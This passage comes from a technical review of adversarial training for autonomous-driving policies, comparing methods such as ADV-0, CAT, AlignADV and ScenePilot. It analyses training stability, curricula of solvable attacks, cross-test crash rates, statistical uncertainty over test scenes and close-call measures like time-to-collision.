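which is the $xy$ game with a shifted centre and a different scale. In driving, circling would mean that the ego goes through timid and careless phases while the adversary switches between attacks. The quality of the final policy would then depend on when training stopped. The ADV-0 experiments test each ego at its best validation checkpoint. This avoids the bad phases, but it also means that the final scores cannot reveal whether circling occurred.

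A penalty on the adversary can stop the circling. Suppose we subtract $\tfrac12y^2$ from the adversary's reward to penalise it for moving away from zero. With η = 0.5, even simultaneous updates spiral inwards, and the distance from zero shrinks by about 13 per cent per step on average. ADV-0's KL penalty should have a similar effect, although nobody has proved this for its neural networks.

### When the adversary makes a system unstable

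Alternating training can fail in worse ways than circling, even in problems that control engineers can solve exactly. One example is a linear-quadratic system, where the next state is a linear function of the current state and both players' actions, and the objective is a sum of squares. Kaiqing Zhang, Bin Hu and Tamer Başar found in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2020) that the usual alternating scheme can produce a controller that makes such a system unstable if the initial controller is not already stable against the adversary.

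A one-dimensional example shows how. Let $x$ be a car's distance from the centre of its lane. At each step the controller removes a fraction $k$ of this distance and the adversary adds a fraction $l$, so that $x_{t+1}=(1-k+l)\,x_t$. The cost of a step is $x^2+(kx)^2-4(lx)^2$, where the last term penalises the adversary for pushing hard. Starting from $x=1$, the total cost is

$$\frac{1+k^2-4l^2}{1-(1-k+l)^2}$$

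With $k=0.5$ and no adversary, the distance halves at every step and the total cost is 1.67. The cost rises to 3.2 at $l=0.4$ and 14.6 at $l=0.49$, and grows without limit as $l$ approaches 0.5. Beyond that point the car no longer returns to its lane. An adversary that follows its gradient for long enough therefore destabilises the car before the controller is next updated.

With $k=0.8$, the cost peaks at about 1.77 when $l$ is near 0.16, and the adversary does worse if it pushes harder than that. Both controllers keep the car in its lane when nothing disturbs it, but only the second is also stable against the adversary.

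Zhang, Hu and Başar also studied a double-loop version, which works out the adversary's best response to each controller before changing the controller. They proved that if the initial controller is stable against the adversary, this version converges to the global optimum and stays stable throughout.

The proofs do not cover neural networks. A driving episode also ends after a few seconds, so its cost cannot become infinite. The nearest equivalent to infinite cost in driving is an adversary that makes almost every episode end in a crash. The analysis still supports starting with a competent ego and strengthening the attacks gradually. All the adversarial training methods in the ADV-0 comparison use the same schedule, which changes how often and how hard the adversary attacks the ego.

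### An ego that learns to stand still

An adversary can become so strong that the ego's best choice is to do nothing. Suppose the ego is waiting at a junction. Under ADV-0's reward without the speed bonus, it earns 50 for crossing and driving 40 metres to its destination, −5 for a crash after five metres, and 0 for waiting. Crossing is worthwhile if the adversary causes a crash in fewer than 91 per cent of attempts. Above that rate, the ego learns to wait.

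This behaviour is hard to unlearn because a waiting ego gathers no experience of crossing, so it cannot learn that the attacks have become weaker. The adversary stops improving too, because every path that misses a stationary ego gives the same return.

An ego that cannot affect the outcome gets no useful training signal, and Wu and colleagues' collapsed robots were nearly in this position. Ma and colleagues' bonus for restraint was an early attempt to prevent such problems.

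### One opponent and old data

The ego also only has to do well against its current opponent. If that opponent always cuts in from the left, the ego can learn to hug the right-hand edge of its lane, which leaves it less prepared for a car from the right. When the adversary switches sides, the ego may forget its first defence while learning the second.

Eugene Vinitsky and colleagues demonstrated this weakness on simulated robots in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (2020). Newly trained adversaries could easily exploit policies that had trained against a single adversary.

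Old data cause a different problem. Algorithms such as PPO discard each batch of experience after using it, while others, including TD3 and SAC, store past transitions in a replay buffer and learn from random samples of them. Reusing data this way is efficient if the transition dynamics stay the same, but every adversary update changes them.

In the two-car game, suppose the adversary raises its cut-in rate from 1 to 40 per cent, and half of the buffer dates from before the change. The ego then learns from data with an average cut-in rate of 20.5 per cent. At that rate, keeping its speed appears to yield 3.9 and braking 2.4, so the ego keeps its speed. Against the current adversary, however, keeping its speed yields −2 and braking 2.8.

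ADV-0 limits the size of the buffer so that most of its data are recent. According to the paper, the remaining old data also help, because they expose the ego to a variety of past attacks and make overfitting less likely. This is plausible, since a buffer emptied at each adversary update would make the ego adapt only to the latest attack. In any case, old data did not prevent TD3 from benefiting from an updated adversary.

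### Populations, anticipation and noise

To counter overfitting, Vinitsky and colleagues train several adversaries from different random starting points and draw one at random for each episode. An ego that hugs one side of the lane then does badly whenever it meets an adversary that attacks from the other side. On robot benchmarks, training against a population produced more robust policies than training against a single adversary. It did about as well as domain randomisation, which varies the simulator's physical parameters at random without an adversary. But each adversary learns more slowly because it gets only a share of the episodes, and nothing forces the adversaries to remain different.

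Huang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training*, change both players' objectives. They argue that a Stackelberg game describes the problem better than a simultaneous one, because engineers fix a policy first and the world tests it afterwards. Their adversary maximises

$$\alpha\,(-J_{\text{ego}})+(1-\alpha)\,V^*$$

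where $V^*$ is the best return that any agent could achieve in the same environment. A third network, the oracle, estimates it, much as the antagonist does in PAIRED. At α = 1 the game is zero-sum, and at α = 0.5 the adversary maximises regret. Lower values reward it for making the environment easier to solve. The algorithm can also adjust α during training.

The ego's update takes into account how the adversary will respond. If $y^*(x)$ is the adversary's best response to $x$, the ego follows

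$$\frac{dJ}{dx}=\frac{\partial J}{\partial x}+\frac{dy^*}{dx}\,\frac{\partial J}{\partial y}$$

Ordinary training uses only the first term. In the $xy$ game the best response is infinite, so the method adds a constant λ to keep the calculation finite. With λ = 1, the ego moves by $\eta(y-x)$ instead of $\eta y$. The extra $-x$ pulls the ego towards the equilibrium, and with η = 0.5 the players now spiral inwards.

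The second term requires second derivatives, whose number grows with the square of the number of parameters. A network with 10,000 parameters has 100 million second derivatives, so large networks need approximations. Huang and colleagues report more stable training and better robustness on robot control and on a highway merging task with several vehicles. The merging task makes this more relevant to traffic than most of the robotics work. However, the oracle requires training another network.

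Gradient methods can also stop in the wrong place. Kamalaruban, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial training with Langevin Dynamics*, give the example

$$f(\theta,\omega)=\theta^2\omega^2-\theta\omega$$

where the ego raises $f$ through θ and the adversary lowers it through ω. The equilibrium is at (0, 0), with a value of 0. But both gradients contain the factor $2\theta\omega-1$, so they vanish wherever $\theta\omega=0.5$. At these points the value is −0.25, which is the worst that the ego can do against that ω, yet its gradient gives it no reason to move. The paper proves that gradient training always ends at such a point if it starts where θω exceeds 0.5.

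The proposed remedy is to add random noise to every step:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\eta\nabla_\theta f+\sqrt{2\eta}\,\epsilon\,\xi$$

where ξ is drawn from a standard normal distribution and ε sets the strength of the noise. The adversary takes similar steps in the opposite direction, and the algorithm averages the parameters over several steps. In the example, the noise moves the players off the bad points and, on average, towards the equilibrium.

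Kamalaruban and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots whose adversary supplied 10 per cent of every action. It generalised to changed conditions better than existing methods did. They also trained policies with noisy updates and no adversary, and these were about as robust as, or more robust than, policies from conventional adversarial training. Part of the robustness that researchers attribute to an adversary may therefore come from how the algorithm searches the parameters. A comparison of driving methods should include a noisy learner without an adversary, but the ADV-0 experiments do not include one.

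### Keeping two critics in agreement

Wu and colleagues penalise attacks on a robot that is already close to falling. They also try to stabilise the critics, the networks that predict the return of each action.

SAC trains two critics and uses the lower prediction, because a single critic tends to be too optimistic. The lower of two numbers equals their average minus half the difference between them. If the critics predict 40 and 20, SAC uses 20, ten points below the average. Wu and colleagues argue that attacks increase this disagreement, so the ego becomes systematically too pessimistic. They add a penalty to the critics' loss:

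$$\frac{(q_0-q_1)^2}{4(S+\delta)}$$

where $q_0$ and $q_1$ are the predictions, $S$ is their average absolute size and δ is a small constant.

Dividing by $S$ only partly achieves its purpose of making the penalty independent of the reward scale. If all rewards become ten times as large, the penalty still grows tenfold, while the critics' ordinary squared error grows a hundredfold. The penalty then has a tenth of its former weight relative to that error, so its coefficient would need retuning.

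Wu and colleagues report higher returns and more stable training than strong baselines on simulated robots. The critic penalty needs no change for driving, because TD3 and SAC both use two critics. The penalty on attacks would need a new measure of risk, perhaps the time to collision. With this penalty, the adversary would attack less when the ego vehicle is already in danger, so the ego vehicle might get too little practice recovering from a second hazard.

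### A curriculum of solvable attacks

Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026), some of whom also worked on ADV-0, criticise the min-max objective itself in *From Attacks to Curricula*. They argue that an unconstrained adversary creates unsolvable scenes, from which the ego learns only to drive timidly. They also object to drawing training scenes at random, because the ego keeps repeating scenes it has already mastered. Their method, AlignADV, changes both the attacks and how scenes are chosen.

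#### Making the attacks solvable

AlignADV starts from the same DenseTNT generator as CAT and ADV-0, with 32 candidate paths per scene. A rule-based expert with access to every other vehicle's future path then drives against each candidate. It brakes if it predicts a collision from the front or side, and accelerates if a car is about to hit it from behind and the road ahead is clear. A candidate counts as solvable if the expert avoids a collision and completes at least 85 per cent of the route.

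The method fine-tunes the generator once, before the ego's training begins, using the same kind of pairwise loss as ADV-0. This method ranks solvable paths above unsolvable ones, whereas ADV-0 ranks paths higher the more they lower the ego's return. If no candidate in a scene is solvable, it ranks paths higher the further they let the expert get. It leaves out scenes in which all the candidates are solvable.

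Fine-tuning reduced the number of unsolvable paths from 606 to 20, raising the share of solvable ones from 96.05 to 99.87 per cent. These figures are consistent with 32 candidate paths in each of the study's 480 scenes. The shortest time to collision still averaged about 0.58 seconds and the paths were about as varied as before, so the attacks did not become noticeably milder.

Only 4 per cent of the original candidates were unsolvable, which makes the problem look smaller than the criticism suggests, but the share was probably higher among the paths CAT selects, since it looks for likely collisions. The rule-based expert also never steers around an obstacle, so a scene that requires a swerve counts as unsolvable, and the generator learns to avoid it.

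#### Predicting which scenes the ego will fail

Testing the current ego in every scene would take too long, so AlignADV predicts the results. It records the ego's steering and acceleration outputs for 149 standard situations, which gives a "behavioural fingerprint" of 298 numbers. It also gives the current ego 20 moments from an earlier drive in the scene, and the ego's two critics and those of two expert policies score the actions it chooses. A neural network uses this information to estimate the probability $\hat p$ that the ego will complete the scene successfully.

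The network predicted 72.9 per cent of outcomes correctly. Among the tenth of cases where it was most confident of failure, 88.5 per cent did fail. Removing the fingerprint lowered these figures only to 72.8 and 87.4 per cent, although Mei and colleagues call it essential. The critics' ratings mattered more, with accuracy falling to 69.7 per cent without their sequence and 69.8 per cent without their summary statistics.

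AlignADV draws each scene with probability proportional to $1-\hat p$, where $\hat p$ is the predicted success rate, so a scene with a predicted rate of 20 per cent is eight times as likely to be drawn as one with 90 per cent. It updates the predictions every 25,000 steps. The chance of generating a new attack rises steadily from zero to 90 per cent by the middle of training, and the library keeps up to five attacks for each original scene.

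This rule gives the greatest weight to scenes the ego almost always fails. A scene that an all-knowing expert can solve may still be far too hard for a beginner. Weighting by $\hat p(1-\hat p)$ would instead favour scenes the ego solves about half the time, which seems closer to the method's stated aim of learnability. Mei and colleagues did not test this.

#### What the curriculum achieved

The researchers trained egos with TD3 on 382 Waymo scenes and tested them on 98 others. The table shows the results in normal traffic and under attack. The last column gives the training steps needed to bring the crash rate in normal traffic below 16 per cent.

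| Training attacks | Choice of scenes | Crashes, normal | Crashes, attacked | Route completed, normal | Route completed, attacked | Steps needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Random | 18.7% | 40.3% | 73.7% | 65.8% | Not reached |
| CAT | Random | 16.0% | 35.8% | 75.7% | 67.7% | 950,000 |
| Solvable | Random | 14.8% | 33.3% | 77.8% | 70.1% | 693,000 |
| Solvable | Fixed difficulty score | 14.7% | 35.5% | 74.5% | 66.2% | 876,000 |
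| Solvable | Ego's past results | 14.9% | 35.0% | 77.1% | 69.2% | 913,000 |
| Solvable | Predicted success | 11.8% | 31.4% | 79.3% | 71.7% | 564,000 |

With random scene selection, solvable attacks lowered the crash rate by 1.2 points in normal traffic and 2.5 points under attack, compared with CAT. Adding the predictions lowered it by a further 3.0 and 1.9 points. Crash rates varied by one to four points between random seeds, so each improvement could be partly due to chance, but the full method did best on every measure. The two simpler ways of choosing scenes were not clearly better than random selection.

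The CAT-trained ego completed more of the route than the one trained without attacks, so the results do not show that CAT made it drive timidly. However, CAT is a weak test of the criticism by Mei and colleagues, because its attacks come from a fixed traffic prior and it does not optimize the unconstrained objective they object to.

The saving of 40.6 per cent in training steps depends heavily on the chosen threshold. CAT finished at 15.95 per cent, so it only just got below 16 per cent near the end. A threshold of 17 per cent might have given a very different figure. The saving also leaves out the preparation. If the expert drove against 32 candidates in each of the 382 training scenes, it made 12,224 drives, or up to about a million simulation steps. Researchers can reuse this work for later egos, but it cancels the saving for a single run.

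### Cost and stability of ADV-0

ADV-0 needs more computation than CAT, mainly because it updates its generator. The researchers measured the computation on two NVIDIA RTX A6000 graphics cards. They then trained each method five times for two million steps to look for instability.

| | CAT | ADV-0 without generator updates | ADV-0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours per million steps | 4.0 | 4.5 | 5.9 |
| Graphics memory | 18.9 GB | 20.7 GB | 23.4 GB |
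| Spread of returns between runs | 2.11 | 1.78 | 2.02 |
| Spread of crash rates between runs | 3.4 points | 2.2 points | 2.8 points |
| Runs that diverged | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

The full method takes 48 per cent longer than CAT. None of its five runs diverged, and its results varied between runs about as much as CAT's did. This is encouraging, but five runs are too few to rule out occasional divergence. Even if 45 per cent of runs diverged, all five would succeed about one time in twenty.

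The test also included no method known to be unstable, so it cannot show which part of ADV-0 keeps training stable. One likely reason for the stability is that the adversary changes slowly. Its learning rate is 0.000005, a sixtieth of the ego's rate under TD3, although the two networks differ too much for an exact comparison.

### Blame for a late crash

One version of ADV-0, which trained the ego with GRPO, was unstable at first. This algorithm uses no critic and instead compares several drives from the same starting point. In its usual form, GRPO gives every action in a drive the same score, based on the total return. A crash at the end therefore lowers the score of all the good driving before it, and training collapsed.

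They replaced this score with a step-aligned advantage. For each of six drives, the method calculates $R_{t,i}$, the discounted reward that drive $i$ still collects from step $t$ onwards. It then compares the drives at the same step:

$$A_{t,i}=\frac{R_{t,i}-\mu_t}{\sigma_t+\epsilon}$$

where $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t$ are the mean and standard deviation over the six drives, and ε is a small constant. A drive that has already ended counts as zero. The method limits the result to between −5 and 5, but this limit has no effect, because a value among six can never lie more than $\sqrt5\approx2.24$ standard deviations from their mean.

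The change helps when a reckless drive earns a lot before it crashes. Suppose five careful drives each cover 60 metres in nine seconds and earn 60, ignoring the speed bonus and discounting. A sixth drives faster, covers 75 metres and crashes at the end, earning 65 after the crash penalty. Under the usual scoring, all its actions get +2.24, including the one that caused the crash. With the step-aligned advantage, the last action gets −2.24, because it is followed only by the crash, while the other drives still have a little progress to make.

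Both methods can still penalise good early driving for a later crash. If the sixth drive matches the others until it crashes at 50 metres, its remaining reward is lower than theirs from the first step, so all its actions get −2.24 under either method. The researchers say the new score attributes a failure to the actions that led to it, but here it does not separate those actions from the rest. A critic could, because it would predict the same return for all six drives until the mistake.

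## How robust policies perform against generated attacks

An ego trained against one kind of attack may learn to counter only that kind. Researchers check for this by cross-testing, which means training egos with several methods and then testing each ego against every method's attacks, including attacks it never encountered in training.

*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* reports how egos trained with five methods perform against generated attacks. The methods are the full ADV-0, ADV-0 with a frozen generator, CAT, a hand-written rule that bends a car's path into the ego's, and recorded traffic alone. Each method was used to train 30 egos on the same 400 scenes, with five random seeds for each of six learning algorithms, making 150 egos in total.

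All the egos then drove the 100 held-out scenes in five versions. One version contained only recorded traffic, and the other four each added attacks from either ADV-0, CAT, the hand-written rule or SAGE. None of the egos had trained against SAGE, a 2025 generator that balances a path's hostility against its realism. The table shows the percentage of scenes in which the egos crashed.

| Ego trained with | Recorded traffic | ADV-0 attacks | CAT attacks | SAGE attacks | Hand-written attacks | Mean |
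|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADV-0 | 15.9 | 28.9 | 27.1 | 26.3 | 21.7 | 24.0 |
| ADV-0, frozen generator | 16.7 | 31.7 | 29.9 | 27.0 | 23.9 | 25.8 |
| CAT | 18.3 | 33.2 | 31.3 | 30.7 | 26.1 | 27.9 |
| Hand-written attacks | 20.1 | 33.1 | 31.1 | 31.2 | 27.9 | 28.7 |
| Recorded traffic only | 20.9 | 37.4 | 36.8 | 33.9 | 31.0 | 32.0 |

ADV-0's ego vehicles crashed least in every column. Across six learning algorithms and five kinds of traffic, ADV-0 beat training on recordings in all 30 comparisons and CAT in 29.

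The crash rates don't support the paper's claim that the other methods often do well against their own attacks and worse against unfamiliar ones. Egos trained on the hand-written attacks crashed more often under those attacks than egos from any other adversarial method. CAT's egos had no advantage under CAT's attacks either. Training against one attack seems to have improved the egos' driving in general, which is good news for adversarial training but leaves much less evidence that the simpler methods overfit.

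### How unfamiliar the attacks were

SAGE is the strictest test because it was new to every ego. Both versions of ADV-0 did clearly better against it than the other methods. However, updating the generator lowered the crash rate under SAGE by only 0.7 points on average. The whole gain came from TD3, where the rate fell by 7 points, while the rate for the other five algorithms rose by half a point on average.

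TD3 also accounts for most of the overall benefit of updating the generator. Averaged over the five kinds of traffic, updating it lowered the other algorithms' crash rates by only 0.2 to 1.8 points. The evidence therefore supports choosing attacks by the ego's return more strongly than it supports retraining the generator.

The column for ADV-0's attacks also seems to come from the frozen generator, because its returns and costs are identical to those the paper reports elsewhere for attacks without generator updates. Against the updated generator, returns fell from 44.6 to 43.5 for fully trained egos and from 41.0 to 39.0 for egos trained with the frozen generator. The full method still had the higher return against the stronger attack, but the paper gives no crash rates for this comparison.

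The attacks are fairly similar because ADV-0, CAT and SAGE all build on the same traffic model, DenseTNT, and each attack sends a single car along a path fixed in advance. The test therefore provides little evidence of how the policies would handle a driver who reacts to the ego vehicle, two cars that close in together, or a pedestrian who steps into the road.

### Robustness and ordinary driving

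In the recorded scenes, ADV-0's egos crashed 15.9 per cent of the time, compared with 20.9 per cent for egos trained on recordings. They also got further along their routes and earned a higher return, 49.6 against 42.9. These results contradict the two-car game, which predicted that a robust ego would drive worse in ordinary traffic.

The most likely explanation is that the baseline egos were poor drivers. An ego that crashes in a fifth of ordinary scenes still has basic skills to learn, such as braking in time, and these help in both ordinary and adversarial traffic. A trade-off should appear only once the ego drives well enough that further protection against attackers reduces its speed or progress.

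Variety may also have helped. An ego trained on recordings meets the same 400 scenes repeatedly, while an adversary keeps changing them. A good control would change the background traffic just as often but without hostile intent. The closest run to this is ADV-0 with a selection temperature of 5, which the paper describes as close to random selection. It produced worse egos than the standard setting, so hostility probably contributes something beyond variety.

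Some results suggest a trade-off between robustness to attacks and performance in recorded traffic. With TD3, updating the generator raised the crash rate in recorded traffic from 16.0 to 18.7 per cent but lowered it under all four attacks. With PPO, egos trained on hand-written attacks completed 61 per cent of the route in recorded traffic, compared with 70 per cent for egos trained on recordings. The other algorithms showed no such loss on average.

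All of these egos are very far from deployable. A scene lasts at most nine seconds, so 100 scenes contain at most 15 minutes of driving, and a crash rate of 15.9 per cent means about one crash per minute. The rate on a real road would be lower, because the researchers chose the scenes for their complex interactions and the recorded cars cannot brake to avoid the ego. But the self-play policies anchored to human driving did far better in replayed traffic, causing collisions in 0.7 per cent of their test scenes. That figure leaves out crashes that were not the policy's fault, and the scenes were not picked for difficulty.

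The ADV-0 egos are small experimental driving policies trained for a million steps, which at ten steps per second is about 28 hours of driving. The self-play policy for Tartu was trained on 57 years of driving. The cross-test is useful for comparing training methods under equal conditions, but it is unknown whether an eight-point gain would hold for a policy that rarely crashes.

### Why the strongest attack is not the best teacher

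The experiment that measured the attack strength of CAT, KING and GOOSE also included ADV-0, which always picked the candidate path it estimated to be worst for the ego.

In 91.1 per cent of scenes, ADV-0's attacks hit an ego vehicle that was replaying its recorded motion. They hit a rule-based ego in 45.8 per cent and a learned ego in 40.7 per cent. Attacks from most other generators hit the learned ego less often, including those from SAGE (35.4 per cent) and SEAL (37.6 per cent), which combines a learned scoring network with a reactive driver. Attacks from the hand-written attack rule hit the learned ego in 69.6 per cent of scenes.

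The next table sets the strength of each attack against the later performance of egos that trained with it.

| Traffic | Crashes it caused for a learned ego | Mean crash rate of egos trained with it |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 16.8% | 32.0% |
| ADV-0, frozen generator | 36.3% | 25.8% |
| CAT | 36.8% | 27.9% |
| ADV-0 | 40.7% | 24.0% |
| Hand-written rule | 69.6% | 28.7% |

Training against some hostile traffic clearly helps, but beyond that, the number of crashes a method causes has little to do with how well its egos perform. CAT and the frozen ADV-0 generator caused almost the same number of crashes, but their egos ended up two points apart. The rule-based method caused by far the most crashes and produced the weakest egos of the four adversarial methods.

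One possible reason is that the egos could not have avoided many of the crashes caused by the hand-written rule, and so learned little from them. An attack can also succeed repeatedly through the same manoeuvre, so the ego gets a lot of practice against only that manoeuvre. The rule fits a smooth curve from the hostile car to the ego's path, which mostly produces cut-ins and sudden braking.

Of these two explanations, lack of variety fits the cross-test better. ADV-0's ego vehicles avoided a crash in 78 per cent of the scenes with hand-written attacks, so most of those attacks were avoidable.

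The hand-written rule's collision rate differs between the two experiments, and the difference is unexplained. In the attack-strength experiment, the rule hit the learned ego, which was trained with PPO on recorded traffic, in 69.6 per cent of scenes. In the cross-test, egos trained in the same way crashed in only 38.1 per cent of scenes under what is supposed to be the same rule. The rates for CAT's attacks are close in the two experiments, at 36.8 and 38.0 per cent. The cross-test may have used a milder version of the rule. If training also used the milder version, the last row of the table combines two different attacks.

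The researchers also updated six copies of the generator, each against an ego with a different learning algorithm, and tested them all against a PPO-trained ego. The copy updated against PPO caused the lowest crash rate, 39.1 per cent, and the copy updated against GRPO caused the highest, 42.0 per cent. The updates therefore seem to have made the traffic harsher in general. If they had taught the generator to exploit the weaknesses of one kind of ego, the copy updated against PPO should have caused the most crashes.

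### Planners that first learned by imitation

The ego policies discussed so far turned each observation directly into steering and acceleration. Many driving systems instead plan a path for the next few seconds that a controller then follows. The ADV-0 experiments included two such planners. PlanTF proposes several paths and scores them, and SMART builds a path piece by piece, much as a language model builds a sentence. Both had first learned to imitate recorded drivers.

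The researchers then fine-tuned both planners in ADV-0's traffic. Once a second, each planner proposed several paths, and a formula scored each path over the next two seconds. The formula rewarded progress and penalised collisions, leaving the road, harsh movements and speeds other than 10 metres per second. Training made the higher-scoring paths more likely.

| | PlanTF before | PlanTF after | SMART before | SMART after |
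|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes, mean of five tests | 35.7% | 26.3% | 39.6% | 30.5% |
| Crashes, recorded traffic | 22.0% | 19.9% | 25.5% | 23.0% |
| Crashes, ADV-0 attacks | 42.0% | 29.3% | 46.0% | 34.0% |
| Route completed, mean of five tests | 62.8% | 67.4% | 58.7% | 63.1% |

Crashes fell by 26 per cent for PlanTF and 23 per cent for SMART. Most of the improvement was against generated attacks, and the gain in recorded traffic was only two or three points.

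The penalty for departing from 10 metres per second grew by 19 per cent for PlanTF and 8 per cent for SMART. The paper attributes this to the planners choosing more cautious speeds in exchange for safety. But planned progress also rose, by 16 and 14 per cent, which makes this explanation doubtful. If the formula adds up progress every tenth of a second, PlanTF's average planned speed rose from about 7.8 to 9.0 metres per second, which is closer to the target. The penalty could still have grown if speeds varied more, for example if the planner braked harder near danger and drove faster elsewhere. For both planners, the change in the penalty was no larger than the reported spread of the results.

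The paper also leaves unclear how much of the gain comes from the adversary. It compares a planner trained only to imitate human drivers with one also trained on a reward that heavily penalizes collisions. Fine-tuning with the same reward in recorded traffic would separate the effect of the reward from that of the adversary, but the paper reports no such run.

Even after fine-tuning, both planners crashed more often than ADV-0's other egos. One suggested reason is that they replan only once a second, which is slow when another car is cutting in. The other is that they learned by imitating human drivers, so they had little experience of recovering from situations those drivers avoided.

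### What a hundred scenes can settle

The test scenes are a sample, and another hundred would have given somewhat different crash rates. For a true rate $p$ and $n$ independent scenes, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.24\times0.76}{100}}\approx0.043$$

One ego that crashes in 24 of 100 scenes could therefore easily have a true rate anywhere between 16 and 32 per cent.

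The paper reports a smaller figure, an average spread of 2.4 points between random seeds, which measures how much the result changes when the researchers repeat the training. It doesn't measure how much the result depends on the choice of scenes, because all five egos drive the same 100. If those scenes happen to be unusually hard, all five do badly together and the spread stays small.

The two sources of error can be separated. Let $p_i$ be the probability that a newly trained ego crashes in scene $i$, and $\bar p$ the average over scenes. Then

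$$\bar p(1-\bar p)=\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(p_i)}_{\text{between scenes}}+\underbrace{\overline{p_i(1-p_i)}}_{\text{within a scene}}$$

More seeds reduce only the second term. If all scenes were equally dangerous, the first term would be zero, and chance alone would make the seeds differ by about 4.3 points. They differ by only 2.4 points, so the crashes must occur largely in the same scenes across seeds. Even with unlimited seeds, an error of roughly $\sqrt{4.3^2-2.4^2}\approx3.5$ points would remain. Testing the same scenes with five kinds of traffic reduces this error somewhat, but much less than five new sets of scenes would.

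For comparing two methods, the situation is better, because both drive the same scenes and a hard set affects both. Suppose one ego crashes in 24 scenes and another in 32. If they had driven separate sets of 100, the standard error of the difference would be 6.3 points, and a gap of eight would mean little. With shared scenes, only those where the outcomes differ matter. If $b$ scenes defeat only the first ego and $c$ only the second, the standard error is

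$$\frac1n\sqrt{\,b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}\,}$$

Suppose both egos fail in 20 scenes, only the first fails in 4, and only the second fails in 12. The standard error of the gap then falls to 3.9 points, about half the gap itself. Averaging over 30 egos per method reduces the error further.

This makes it likely that ADV-0's egos are better than those trained on recordings, at least in scenes of this kind. The 1.8-point gain from updating the generator is much harder to establish. If two egos had different outcomes in one scene out of ten, a test would need about 1,200 scenes for a gap of that size to reach two standard errors. The Waymo dataset contains more than 100,000 scenes, so a larger test is feasible.

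The paper does not give results for individual scenes, so readers cannot do the paired calculation themselves. The pairing is also imperfect if each generator bases its attack on the ego's own earlier drive, as in the attack-strength experiment, because two egos then start from the same scene but face different hostile paths.

The choice of checkpoint is another problem. The researchers tested each ego at the checkpoint with its best validation result, but the paper does not specify which scenes they used for validation. If they also validated on the test scenes, all the crash rates are too low, and methods whose results fluctuate more during training benefit more from choosing the best checkpoint.

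### Earlier results from CAT

CAT's original 2023 training experiment had the same basic design but used only TD3. Zhang and colleagues trained egos on 400 Waymo scenes and tested them on 100 others, both in recorded traffic and under CAT's attacks.

| Ego trained with | Crashes, recorded | Crashes, CAT attacks | Route completed, recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | 19.9% | 43.3% | 72.9% |
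| Hand-written attacks | 15.6% | 30.3% | 62.4% |
| CAT attacks fixed in advance | 17.2% | 37.0% | 68.9% |
| CAT attacks on the current ego | 13.4% | 28.2% | 72.5% |

The third row comes from attacks that CAT aimed at the human driver's recorded drive before training began. Aiming them at the current ego instead lowered the crash rate by a further 3.7 points in recorded traffic and 8.8 points under attack, which supports the idea that attacks should adapt as the ego learns. The hand-written attacks reduced crashes almost as much as CAT did, but the ego trained on them completed ten points less of the route, the clearest case of excessive caution in these experiments.

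CAT supplied all the attacks, so this was not a full cross-test. When the ADV-0 researchers repeated CAT's training with TD3, its egos crashed in 16.0 per cent of recorded scenes and 34.3 per cent of attacked ones. The learnability study obtained 16.0 and 35.8 per cent. In all three experiments, CAT's egos crashed less than egos trained on recordings, but the rates depend on the set-up. ADV-0's crash rate of 18.7 per cent with TD3 in recorded traffic should therefore be compared with the repeated run, not with CAT's original 13.4 per cent. In the repeated run, CAT's egos crashed 2.7 points less often than ADV-0's in recorded traffic but did worse under all four attacks.

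### ScenePilot's fine-tuning

Ruan and colleagues report the largest improvement. Their ego vehicle crashed in 85.4 per cent of test cases before fine-tuning, in 7.2 per cent after fine-tuning on scenes from ScenePilot, and in 13.4 per cent after fine-tuning on scenes from ChatScene, a competing generator.

These figures come from eight copies of the ego, each fine-tuned on one type of scene, such as lane changes or red-light running, and tested only on that type. Each type had ten routes, eight for training and two for testing, with about 40 test cases. Even a copy with no crashes in 40 cases could have a true crash rate of 7 per cent.

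ScenePilot's advantage over ChatScene is also uneven. Its ego crashed far less often in lane changes (12.5 against 55 per cent) and unprotected left turns (7.5 against 40 per cent). ChatScene's ego crashed less often with obstacles on straight roads (5 against 20 per cent) and in turns (2.5 against 17.5 per cent). Neither ego crashed in three of the eight scenario types.

The starting rate of 85.4 per cent is high partly because the ego observes only four numbers and partly because ScenePilot keeps the ten most dangerous of this same ego's drives on each route. A changed ego may escape some of these attacks simply because it drives differently, as happened in KING's experiments. Ruan and colleagues do not report results for an ego fine-tuned in ordinary traffic, which would show how large this effect is.

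Long fine-tuning could also teach the ego vehicle to stop and wait. To avoid this, the researchers compared checkpoints and reported the one with the fewest collisions among those that completed more than 30 per cent of the route. That threshold is low, although an overall score that includes route completion also rose, from 0.53 to 0.90. If the same cases were used to choose the checkpoint and to measure its final collision rate, that rate looks better than it would in new scenes.

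ScenePilot's 7.2 per cent and ADV-0's 24.0 per cent cannot be ranked against each other, because ScenePilot tested specialist policies in constructed CARLA scenes, while ADV-0 tested general driving policies in altered recordings of real traffic. A comparison would require training the same ego policy with each method and testing both versions against both kinds of attack.

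## Testing against real long-tail risk

Cross-testing shows whether an ego vehicle can survive generated attacks. It doesn't show whether the vehicle would survive rare events that happened to real drivers, or how often it would crash on the road. Recordings can help test the vehicle on those rare events. Estimating its crash rate requires either driving an enormous distance or correcting for how often the test creates danger.

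### Measuring a close call

Recorded traffic contains very few crashes, so researchers search it for close calls. The two most common measures of closeness are both times.

Time-to-collision (TTC) is the time until two road users would hit each other if both kept their speed and course. For one car following another,

$$\text{TTC}=\frac{\text{gap}}{\text{closing speed}}$$

An ego vehicle travelling at 15 m/s, 12 metres behind a car travelling at 9 m/s, has a TTC of 12/(15 − 9) = 2 seconds. If the car in front were also travelling at 15 m/s, the TTC would be infinite even with a gap of two metres, so TTC misses some dangerous tailgating.

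When two road users' paths cross, post-encroachment time (PET) is the time between the first one leaving the crossing area and the second one entering it. If a car clears the area 4.0 seconds into a scene and the ego enters it at 4.8 seconds, the PET is 0.8 seconds. An ego travelling at 15 metres per second would have been 12 metres from the area when the other car cleared it. PET is measured from what happened, unlike TTC, which is a prediction that changes from moment to moment.

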